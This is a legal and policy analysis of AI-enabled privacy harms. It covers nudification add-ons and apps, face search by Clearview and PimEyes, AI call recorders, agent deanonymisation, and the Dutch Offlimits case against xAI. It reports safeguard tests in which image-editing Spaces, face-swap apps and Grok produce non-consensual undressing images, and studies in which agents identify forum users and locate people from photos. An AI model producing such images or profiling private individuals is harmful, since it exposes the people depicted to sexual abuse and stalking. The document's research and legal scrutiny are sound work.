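Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured how common such add-ons are. Using public data up to December 2024, they counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular hub for image models. Of these, 80 percent were LoRAs, and the models had 14.9 million downloads in total. They also examined 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and the larger hub Hugging Face. Judging by their names and descriptions, about 2,080 of these variants were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 percent of those people were women.

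For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures, so the study counts tools rather than acts of abuse. Many of the models may never have produced a nude. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2 percent had the tag "nude". But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Civitai also let users offer rewards for new models, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one request for a model of a private person.

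Civitai's ban covered the pictures on its site but not the models that could make them, so an uploader who advertised such a model with clothed examples did not break the rules.

On Hugging Face, people don't even need to download anything. The site's "Spaces" let visitors run a model in their browser, often on the company's own infrastructure. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tested these Spaces in three ways for the nonprofit AI Forensics:

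- They had a language model read the code of the most popular Spaces. It found checks on finished images or videos in 3 percent of them, and no checks on prompts or uploaded pictures.
- They asked the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces to make a person in an AI-generated picture topless. Seven of nine complied.
- They opened image-editing Spaces of their own, which returned only an error message, and recorded what visitors asked for. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual.

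About 650 of the sexual requests, or 83 percent, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture. Around 50 targeted a minor. The researchers recorded no accounts, so the figures count requests rather than users, and a visitor who got the error message may have reworded the request and tried again. The researchers also could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. Even so, these Spaces did not advertise sexual use, and a hub that has read these figures should expect similar requests from its visitors.

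Hugging Face has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform isn't technically possible. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether it had tried. She also asked whether Hugging Face, the person who runs the Space or the model's developer is supposed to prevent misuse. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images. Hugging Face may still be unable to check every prompt, but it wouldn't have to if it could find the unsafe Spaces and require their operators to add a filter.

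### Nudification apps in the stores

App stores approve each app before they offer it, so they have more opportunity than a model hub to stop a bad one. Campaign for Accountability's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (2026) reports that in January its research arm, the Tech Transparency Project, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent. According to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026), these apps had been downloaded more than 700 million times and had earned over $117 million, of which the stores take a share. Apple had rated some of them suitable for children as young as four. Some of the apps have other uses, so the downloads don't measure abuse.

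In April the same group looked at how people find the apps. Nearly 40 percent of the top results for searches such as "nudify" and "undress" could alter images of women in this way, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). Some appeared in paid positions or in the stores' own search suggestions. Ticong (2026), in *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads*, gives a lower total than in January. Total downloads of the same apps can't fall, so the April report must have counted a different set, and the lower total isn't evidence of a decline.

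In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) ran a more careful test on apps that don't look like nudification tools. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap", found 420 apps, and tested the 155 that worked and let users combine any two pictures. In each app they tried to put an AI-generated face on an AI-generated nude body, using four pairs that varied by sex and skin tone. Seventy percent of the tested apps had no technical safeguard against this (80 percent in Apple's store and 59 percent in Google's).

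None of the apps was described as a nudification app, so a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have approved them all. The reviewer could have caught most of them by spending a few minutes testing with a nude picture. These apps would also fall outside a law like Tennessee's, which depends on a tool's primary purpose.

### What hubs, stores and payment firms changed

Payment firms caused the biggest change on the hubs. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai lost its card processor from 23 May 2025. That month Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment firms and new laws. Tensor.Art, a similar site, then "temporarily" restricted pornographic content in general and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

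The bans made such models harder to find but didn't get rid of them. Civitai gave uploaders some time before removing their files, and users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they downloaded the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Hugging Face deleted some after press reports in 2025. A year later, Transformer found one user on the site offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures, all against the site's rules.

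Apple told CNBC in January that it had removed 28 of the apps on the Tech Transparency Project's list, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). In May, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined a coalition of 55 groups that asked state attorneys general to sue Apple and Google over their app stores.

Payment firms are effective because they can act within days and don't need to prove anything, but this also makes them a poor substitute for law. No judge reviews their decisions, a woman in one of the pictures cannot make them act, and when they cut off a site they may also cut off lawful pornography.

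American law gives the stores little reason to do more. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Apple from their claims over allowing the app into its store. The stores may be more exposed over in-app payments, on which they take a commission. In a 2022 case about casino-style games, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 protected Apple and Google for hosting and promoting the apps, but not for processing in-app payments. A claimant could try the same argument over nudification apps, but she would still need a law that makes processing the payment wrongful, such as California's rule against knowingly facilitating sexual deepfakes.

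The UK's planned ban on supplying such tools has since become law but isn't in force yet, Transformer reports.

### Whether a model contains personal data

In Europe, much depends on whether the model file itself is personal data. If it is, everyone who publishes it or passes it on may have duties under the GDPR, even if they never see users' prompts.

The Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model contains no personal data. The model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments like "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and stores only numbers that represent how fragments relate to one another. According to the regulator, those numbers reflect patterns of language and don't refer to a particular Mia Müller the way an exam script refers to its candidate. Researchers have extracted training data from models, but the regulator doesn't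 consider such attacks a realistic way to identify anyone, because they take too much work and may be illegal. On this view, storing a model isn't processing personal data, and Mia Müller can demand the correction of what a chatbot says about her but has no rights over the model itself.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted five months later, rejects such a general answer. A model can "absorb" personal data in its parameters, so regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining training data about anyone from it, by extraction or by ordinary queries, is insignificant. A model that anyone can download may need to be more resistant to extraction than one that only a company's employees can use. A model designed to reproduce a person in the training data can't be anonymous. The EDPB's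 example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it.

Hamburg's reasoning is somewhat persuasive for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, but barely persuasive for an add-on trained on 20 photos of one woman. The add-on exists to reproduce her face, and a single prompt is enough to do it. The Hamburg paper covers only language models, and it accepts that anyone who fine-tunes a model on personal data needs a legal basis. The EDPB's voice example applies almost exactly to the add-on.

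For most base models, the dispute over whether the model contains personal data matters less to affected people than it might seem. If a user uploads a classmate's photo to an image editor, the editor can alter it even if its model was never trained on images of her. Proving that the model contains someone else's data would not help her.

At least two other regulators take positions closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. In October 2024, two months before the EDPB's opinion, Baden-Württemberg's regulator recognised that numbers in a model may make a person identifiable, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

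In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the CNIL, the French regulator, expects developers who train a model on personal data to document whether it is anonymous, which in most cases means testing it with attacks themselves. If the model isn't anonymous, the GDPR's duties extend to every company that handles it, including distributors. In serious cases, the CNIL may order the developer to retrain or remove the model.

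### What follows for someone who shares a model

A hobbyist who shares a model add-on of a real woman's likeness on a public hub is probably processing her personal data. He needs a legal basis, and he can't rely on the household exemption, because he is making the add-on available to anyone.

The hub may also be a controller. In *Russmedia*, the CJEU held that a marketplace that published users' advertisements for its own commercial purposes was a controller, and a hub that profits from its users' models looks similar. The hub might then have to check files that are likely to contain sensitive data before publishing them. It could reply that model weights reveal nothing about a woman's sex life until somebody uses them. That is a fair argument against applying the ban on processing sensitive data, but the hub would still need a legal basis for publishing weights that can reproduce her face.

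Companies that build on someone else's model also get conflicting advice. The EDPB expects them to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully, while Hamburg's data protection authority holds that the developer's violations don't affect them.

Withdrawing a model is harder than publishing it. A controller who has to erase data must normally tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, point out that companies rarely know who is more than one step away from them in the supply chain, so they can't trace all the models derived from theirs. The CNIL (2026) has built a tool that shows the ancestors and descendants of models on Hugging Face, but it can't show copies on private computers. A hub can easily erase an add-on that reproduces one person's face by deleting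 the file, but this may achieve little if copies are uploaded again, as happened with the 5,000 re-uploaded models.

### Modified models and free releases

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its new provider under the AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The smallest models the guidelines normally treat as general-purpose took about 10²³ operations to train. A modification that takes fifteen minutes on a home graphics card uses roughly 10¹⁷ operations, about 300,000 times fewer than the threshold for even those models.

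In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This suits these add-ons better than a computing threshold alone, because a tiny file can create a serious risk for one person.

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from its list of forbidden practices, which now includes nudification. The ban applies only to AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The ban can therefore apply to a company's free undressing app, but probably not to the model add-on that makes the app dangerous. A hobbyist who runs such an app could also argue that he isn't placing it on the market, which under the Act requires a commercial activity.

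The new Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which will exempt most hobbyists. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploaders of "Celebrity" models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, or some 50 cents each. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers has a weaker claim to the exemption. A firm that builds a free model into a paid app is also liable for defects in the model. A person who substantially modifies a product and then markets it counts as its manufacturer, and Hacker and Holweg want the test for substantial modification to match the test for new providers.

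### Published knowledge or a foreseeable harm

Defenders of open release compare it to publishing knowledge, as in an anatomy textbook, whose author would not be sued over a reader's drawing. The comparison has some support in American law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Open release also lets researchers examine and improve a model, and CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024) counts such benefits in a developer's favour, provided there are safeguards.

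An image model differs from an anatomy textbook because the textbook's reader still has to learn to draw, whereas someone who downloads the model can produce the picture without learning anything. Hardly anyone reads a model's billions of parameters for their ideas. The developer also chooses deliberately to release the model, can't reverse the release, and can foresee its victims as a group, if not by name. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44 percent of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people.

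Foreseeability alone is too broad a test for liability. People can fine-tune almost any capable image model for abuse, so a developer that was liable for every foreseeable misuse couldn't release any of them. A more reasonable test is whether the developer took the precautions it could have taken before release without undue burden, such as removing nude images from the training data or testing how readily the model undresses people in photos. A developer that did these things has a good defence if someone else later removes the safeguards, but one that trained on pornography and released the model untested does not. Someone who makes an add-on for generating images of a particular woman can't claim ignorance of its purpose, because all it adds to the model is her likeness.

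The Tennessee teenagers' claim against Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, may test some of this in court. Causation could be their hardest problem. They would have to show that the abuser used the company's model, and the company could argue that, without it, he would have downloaded another developer's model.

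## Face search, profiling and AI recorders

Face search engines, AI recorders and many chatbots violate privacy with true information, such as a stranger's name or what someone said in a meeting. Unlike with fake nudes, there is no question of whether a fabrication counts as personal data. A company also has a harder time calling itself a mere toolmaker if it owns the database its customers search, or if its servers receive a conversation while people are still talking. The main dispute is whether the company is liable only for its own conduct or also for what its customers do.

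### Clearview's database

Clearview AI, an American company, copies pictures of faces from public websites and sells searches of them. Its software represents each face as a numerical template and stores similar templates close together. A client uploads a photo of an unknown person and gets back up to 120 similar pictures, with links to the pages they came from. In October 2022 the database held over 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

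The British tribunals treated building the database and running clients' searches as two activities. Clearview accepted that it was the controller for building the database. No client tells it which pictures to copy, and it keeps them whether or not anyone searches for the people in them.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in May 2024, mainly for processing biometric data without a legal basis. Four accompanying orders effectively required the company to stop its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The regulator found that Clearview "independently determines which personal data they collect", as quoted in CAIDP's *Dutch Watchdog Fines Clearview AI € 30.5 Mio for Privacy Breach*, so the regulator didn't need to show that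 any client had misused a search.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. The wording fits a company that builds such a database much better than a client that only searches it.

### Clients' searches

Clearview's clients can be liable for their own searches. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. The Dutch regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, warned that Dutch organisations using it could expect "hefty fines", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

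Clearview may share responsibility for those searches. The First-tier Tribunal, which heard the British case first, found that Clearview and its clients were joint controllers. Clearview helped determine the purposes by offering the service only for law enforcement and national security, and it helped determine the means by matching the photos its clients supplied. On this reasoning, a company that restricts what its customers may do can become more responsible for what they do. That creates a slightly perverse incentive to avoid restrictions, but the alternative would let a company choose its customers' purposes and then disclaim responsibility for them.

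The appeal was about whether British law applied to Clearview. The ICO had fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022, but Clearview has no office in the UK and its remaining clients were abroad. The GDPR applies to such a company if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview argued that this applies only to whoever does the monitoring, and that it couldn't know what its clients did with the results.

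The Upper Tribunal rejected this in October 2025. It held that a company's processing can be related to monitoring by somebody else, and that Clearview's marketing showed it knew in general how clients used the service. It also held that Clearview monitors people itself, even though no employee looks at the pictures. The judges compared the database to a camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors the guests even if nobody watches the recording. One man's pictures showed him drinking, holding a wad of cash, carrying a handgun, and spending time with the same child on different occasions. Clearview had collected and sorted all this before any client searched for him.

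That second finding matters more for other tools. If collecting and sorting the pictures is already monitoring, a company can't escape the law by finding clients outside its reach, such as foreign governments.

The judgment decided only that the ICO had the power to act, and sent the question of whether Clearview broke the law back to the lower tribunal. It also doesn't make Clearview liable for harms such as a wrongful arrest after a false match. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. Clearview must lose if the court agrees that it monitors people itself, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Clearview denies this and says that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over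 facial recognition as monitoring*.

### Illinois and its biometric statute

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but Illinois has had a Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) since 2008. The act requires private companies to get a person's written consent before collecting their face scan or voiceprint. The person can sue over a violation without proving any further harm. Texas and Washington have similar statutes, but only public authorities can enforce them.

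BIPA can apply to both the builder of a face database and its private customers, because it covers companies that create or obtain biometric data. Plaintiffs in a group of class actions therefore sued both Clearview and a former customer, the department store chain Macy's. But the act doesn't apply to state or local agencies. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors, so Clearview is usually the only realistic defendant.

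A separate settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022 barred Clearview from giving private parties access to the database unless it complied with BIPA. Clearview also blocked searches of photos whose location data placed them in Illinois. The block had limited effect because, by the company's estimate, only 2 percent of its images carried location data, but Clearview also stopped creating face data from pictures on websites with words like "Chicago" in their addresses.

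Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so it settled the class actions by offering the class the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company, payable if it was sold or went public. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 percent of its revenue since the settlement's approval. Compensation for the people in the database would have depended on the company continuing to do what they had sued it for. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that this made class members endorse the conduct they said was unlawful.

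On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court set the settlement aside for a different reason. Nobody in the negotiations had represented the class members outside Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, who were to get one share each, while members in Illinois got ten and those in the other three states got five. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, wrote that unequal shares might well be reasonable because the states' laws differ. The court also saw nothing inherently wrong with the stake, or with a settlement that let Clearview carry on as before.

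Companies also now face smaller potential damages under BIPA. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that a person can now recover once, rather than once per scan, even in cases already pending when the legislature changed the rule in 2024.

### PimEyes and searches by private persons

Anyone can use PimEyes, a face search engine that began in Poland and later moved outside the EU. A subscriber uploads a picture and gets links to other pictures of the same face. In 2022, Kashmir Hill tested it for the New York Times on a dozen colleagues, with their permission, and it found photos of all of them. The results don't include names, but the linked pages often do.

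PimEyes says that people may use it only to search for themselves or for someone who has consented. It is hard to believe that users all follow this rule, because the site relied on their promises and didn't check whose face they uploaded. In 2023 it began to block searches for children's faces and said it had banned more than 200 accounts over inappropriate searches of children, so evidently some users were searching for other people. The block shows that the company can examine a photo before it searches. It could ask each user for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded picture, as banks do when they open accounts online.

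Even if every user searched only for their own face, PimEyes would have to justify its database, because each search compares that face with the faces of millions of people who never agreed to be included. Baden-Württemberg's regulator opened proceedings against the company in December 2022.

The rule might even count against PimEyes over individual searches. A court that followed the First-tier Tribunal could say that PimEyes, like Clearview, helps determine the purposes of a search by deciding which purposes it permits. PimEyes can reply that it forbids stalkers' searches. But *Russmedia* treated the marketplace as a controller although it did not share the advertiser's malicious aim, and PimEyes also earns money from subscriptions regardless of whose face a user uploads. This matters because a man who privately looks up a woman he saw on a train may fall under the household exemption,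 which would leave PimEyes as the only possible controller.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from Meta's camera glasses to a program that sent passing faces to PimEyes, used a language model to pick out names from the results, and looked up addresses on people-search sites. They didn't release the program. If somebody built a similar one for stalking, PimEyes would be a better defendant than Meta, because PimEyes would have supplied the step that turned an unknown face into a name, while the glasses would have contributed little more than any hidden camera.

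### AI note-takers and California's wiretap law

A recorder captures information that was never public, and the person who turns it on is usually a party to the conversation. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows recording if one party agrees. California's penal code is stricter. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and section 631 forbids reading the contents of a communication in transit without that consent. A private person can sue under either section.

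These laws date from 1967, when an eavesdropper was usually a person or a device on the line. Under section 631, a party to a conversation doesn't count as eavesdropping on it. If a shop records a customer's call on its own tape recorder, the recorder's maker doesn't hear the call. But a detective is a third party if the shop secretly lets him listen in. An AI call assistant resembles the tape recorder because the shop uses it as a tool. It also resembles the detective, because another company's computers receive the call and analyse what the customer says.

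#### Capability or actual use

Judges disagree about when the vendor counts as a third party rather than an extension of its customer. Under the actual-use test, it is a third party only if it uses the conversation for its own ends. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the usual authority for this test, a diet company had used a vendor's software to record what visitors did on its website. The judge held that the vendor was an extension of the company because nobody alleged that the vendor had itself used the data.

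Under the capability test, it is enough that the vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), Judge Charles Breyer reasoned that section 631 forbids reading a communication and separately forbids using what was learned, so the ban on use would be almost redundant if reading counted only when use followed.

*Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to AI. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu. They alleged that, without their knowledge, Google's software listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested answers to the agents. Google pointed to contract terms that required its customers' permission before it trained AI on their data. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in February 2025. She held that the plaintiffs had to allege only that Google was able to use the calls, not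 that it had done so.

The plaintiff in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* phoned Domino's to order a pizza, and an AI assistant run by ConverseNow took the order, including her name, address and card number. She alleged that ConverseNow used such calls to improve its own products. In August 2025 the judge let her main claims proceed. The case is less useful for choosing between the tests, because a vendor that does what she alleges fails both.

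The argument from the statute's wording is good, but the capability test can reach too far, because almost any company that processes speech on its own servers is technically able to copy it. A sensible version would depend on whether the vendor has kept both access to the conversations and a right to reuse them. A vendor that deletes each recording immediately and has promised in its contract never to train on it looks like a tape recorder. Google's terms are a harder case because Google needed permission from Verizon or Hulu, not from the caller.

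Both rulings came at an early stage, and neither binds California's own courts. Plaintiffs still need evidence at later stages. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), which concerned a shoe company's chat window, the Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for the company because there was no evidence that its vendor had read messages in transit. Interception in transit will be easier to prove with AI call assistants, which have to analyse what the caller is saying to suggest an answer during the call.

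#### Otter.ai

Otter.ai sells an assistant that joins video meetings and writes the minutes. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued the company in August 2025 over a Zoom call in which another participant had used the assistant. The complaint alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent and used the conversation to train its speech recognition. It also alleges that Otter did not ask the other participants for consent if the meeting's host had an account, and asked at most the host if the host had none. The federal court in San José combined the case with several later ones as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. Some plaintiffs also rely on BIPA, because software that tells speakers apart may create voiceprints.

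Otter can argue that its assistant appears in the list of participants, so anyone who stays in the meeting agrees to the recording. This is reasonable if people notice the assistant and can object, though an employee in a meeting with her boss may not feel free to. The argument is weaker for training AI on the recordings, because someone who accepts that a colleague wants minutes hasn't obviously accepted that Otter may use her voice to improve its product. Otter's privacy policy said it trained on de-identified recordings, but the company must first receive and process the originals to remove the names.

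### Profiles by chatbots and agents

A chatbot with web access can read fifty pages about someone and write a profile with the person's employer, relatives, habits and probable address. Face search is moving toward similar profiling. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a search into automated research on someone's background and associates.

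Lermen, Paleka and colleagues measured how well agents connect scattered facts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real identities they could check, removed direct identifiers from the users' profiles, and asked an AI agent with web access to work out who they were. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no name in the rest, so about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. These users had originally linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably been less careful than people who want to hide. In practice, each wrong name could also send an angry user to a stranger's home.

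Photos can also reveal where people are. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model on 50 photos of people, and it located 30 of them (60 percent) to within a mile. The sample was small, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. But o3 is old by now, and newer models are more capable. Street layouts and front gardens were among the most useful clues. A user can therefore learn roughly where a woman lives from a photo of her, even if she didn't say where it was taken.

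The fact that information was already public gives a provider little protection in Europe. The CJEU treated Google as a controller in *Google Spain* partly because a search for a name produces a structured overview of a person's life. A chatbot that writes the overview itself produces it even more directly. Inferences can also be sensitive data. The court held in *OT* (2022) that publishing the name of a person's partner can reveal the person's sexual orientation, so an agent that infers such details for a user may need explicit consent from the person concerned.

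American privacy torts are much less useful here, because they rarely protect facts that anyone could have looked up. The best precedent for an affected person is *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), which concerned a human service. An internet-based investigator had sold a man the work address of Amy Boyer, whom he then murdered. New Hampshire's highest court held that people who sell such information owe a duty of care to the person concerned, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks of selling it. A claimant could argue that an AI provider owes the same duty when its agent finds a home address for a user who has just described his obsession with the woman living there. The provider would answer that it didn't know the user and sold general research, not an address. That argument is strong for an ordinary request, such as one for a plumber's phone number, but weak if the user's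 messages showed the danger.

#### Grok Bot and private messages

Agents that read a user's email or messages expose information about everyone who writes to him. In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI models on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had paused this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays reporting by POLITICO. The regulator called the practice a serious concern, but its request isn't a finding that X broke the law.

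On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission was blunter about agents in general. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) says that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". Several companies, which the statement doesn't name, had planned to do this and have now promised not to. The statement also says that people who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know it exists. Even if the recipient consents to the agent reading his inbox, he can't consent on their behalf to a company keeping what they wrote.

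### When reuse changes the vendor's position

Suppose a dentist's surgery uses an AI assistant to answer the phone. If the vendor only transcribes the calls on the surgery's instructions, it is normally a processor under the GDPR. If it decides to train its own model on the calls, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for the training. It then needs its own legal basis for using the patients' words, and the surgery's permission does not provide one. In California, the same decision makes the vendor a third party under either test.

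| What the vendor does with the calls | Role under the GDPR | Actual-use test in California | Capability test in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes and deletes them, with no right to reuse them | Processor | The surgery's tool | Probably the surgery's tool |
| Keeps them and may reuse them, but hasn't | Processor, unless it keeps them for its own ends | The surgery's tool | Third party |
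| Trains its own model on them | Controller for the training | Third party | Third party |
| Removes names first, then trains | Controller at least for removing the names for that purpose | Probably a third party | Third party |

A vendor that counts as a third party can still defend itself by showing that the callers consented. But a company can be liable even if it doesn't reuse data. BIPA requires written consent for a voiceprint even if the vendor makes it only for its customer, and Clearview is a controller for its database because it built it for its own use.

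A vendor that trains on its customers' calls is responsible for that reuse, but not for everything a customer does. If a receptionist at the surgery sends a patient's transcript to the patient's ex-husband, the vendor doesn't become liable merely because it trained on the same call. The patient would have to show that the vendor had failed in a duty of its own, for instance by letting every employee download every transcript.

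## What an affected person can obtain

A woman who finds that Grok has made a picture of her undressed may want xAI to stop making such pictures, every site to delete the existing ones, compensation, and punishment for whoever was responsible. She usually has to pursue these aims separately, against different defendants, and some take much longer than others. The quickest result against xAI so far came from a Dutch court, in a case that no victim had to bring.

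### Stopping the tool

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued X.AI, X Corp. and XIUC because it thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, 2026). It used summary proceedings, a Dutch procedure for urgent cases in which a judge gives a provisional decision after a short hearing. Offlimits applied on 19 February 2026, and the Amsterdam District Court (2026) ruled five weeks later, on 26 March.

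Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's shared interests. The foundation normally has to meet a list of requirements, but the judge applied a lighter version because Offlimits had a non-profit aim and asked for no damages. Offlimits therefore didn't have to name any victims or show how many people it represented. The companies objected that Offlimits hadn't tried hard enough to negotiate. The judge rejected this because Offlimits had written to them on 4 February and heard nothing until after it had served the summons.

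The companies are based in the US and Ireland, so the judge also had to explain why a Dutch court could hear the case. Article 79(2) of the GDPR lets people sue a controller in the country where they live. The judge applied this rule to the undressing claims against X.AI and XIUC and treated Offlimits itself as the person whose data were at stake. That is odd, because Offlimits is a foundation and only living people have personal data. The Dutch residents it represented would have been a better basis. Child sexual abuse material may not show a real person, so for those claims the judge relied on ordinary rules about where harm occurs and which claims belong together.

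#### One video against a categorical denial

On 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could make intimate pictures of real people without their consent. On 9 March, after the two sides met, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him slowly undressing. Grok made the video without checking whether he had agreed.

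The companies answered that they had tried the same prompts and that Grok had refused them on X. The judge still had doubts, partly because the companies' position was inconsistent. They said Grok couldn't make child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They had not tested prompts that gave a child's age because, they said, this is illegal.

One video was enough here because the companies had ruled out any failure and had given the judge little concrete evidence that their filters worked. The video doesn't show how often Grok failed. A company that admitted to occasional failures and produced good test results would be harder to defeat in court with a single example.

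#### The orders

The judge forbade X.AI to generate or distribute sexual images in which Grok partly or wholly undresses Dutch residents without their explicit consent. X.AI also may not produce or offer child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. XIUC may not offer Grok as part of X while X.AI breaks either ban. X Corp. doesn't serve the Netherlands, and the order against it depends only on the ban on undressing Dutch residents, because the judge had no power over pictures of fictional people that circulate abroad. All three companies had to explain in writing how they were complying.

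Each company owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day, or part of a day, on which it disobeys, up to €10 million. If all three disobeyed every day, they would together owe the maximum of €30 million after 100 days. The penalties would then stop, and Offlimits would have to ask a court for new ones.

The undressing ban is stricter than the EU's ban in Article 5 of the AI Act in two respects. It covers partial undressing, which may include bikini pictures, and it has no exception for a provider with good safeguards. The judge had little sympathy for the companies on this point and observed that they would owe nothing if they really made such pictures impossible, as they claimed to.

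The order against X.AI protects only people who live in the Netherlands, so X.AI would owe nothing under it for undressing a woman in England in a picture. Offlimits (2026) says the ban applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. This is a fair prediction of what X.AI has to do in practice, since the simplest way to protect Dutch residents is to stop Grok from undressing anyone.

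#### Whether the judgment settles liability

Three paragraphs of the judgment support a narrower reading than some accounts give, which make it sound like a ruling on liability. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, writes that the defendants "were found to be contributing to illegal online behaviour". The Star's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026) describes the decision as one of the first in which a judge has considered xAI's responsibility for creating such tools.

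In paragraph 4.5, the judge relies on X.AI's and XIUC's own privacy policies to treat them as controllers when deciding whether a Dutch court can hear the case. The judge doesn't examine who determines the purposes and means of making a picture, and doesn't mention *Russmedia*. XIUC's policy, as the judge describes it, concerns the data of X's users, and a woman in a picture may never have used X. X.AI's policy covers Dutch residents in general. That could help other claimants, because a company that calls itself the controller in its privacy policy will find it awkward to deny this in court.

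Paragraph 4.20 is the best support for the broader reading. The judge held that undressing pictures made without consent violate the GDPR, without naming an article, and that facilitating child sexual abuse material violates unwritten standards of proper conduct. The judge also found it sufficiently plausible that the companies thereby contribute, unlawfully and "culpably", to a climate of online abuse. The Dutch text (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) uses *toerekenbaar* for "culpably", which means that the law can attribute the wrong to the companies and doesn't always require blame. Dutch lawyers define liability in these terms. But plausibility is enough only for a provisional order, and contributing to a climate of abuse is different from owing a particular woman damages for a particular picture.

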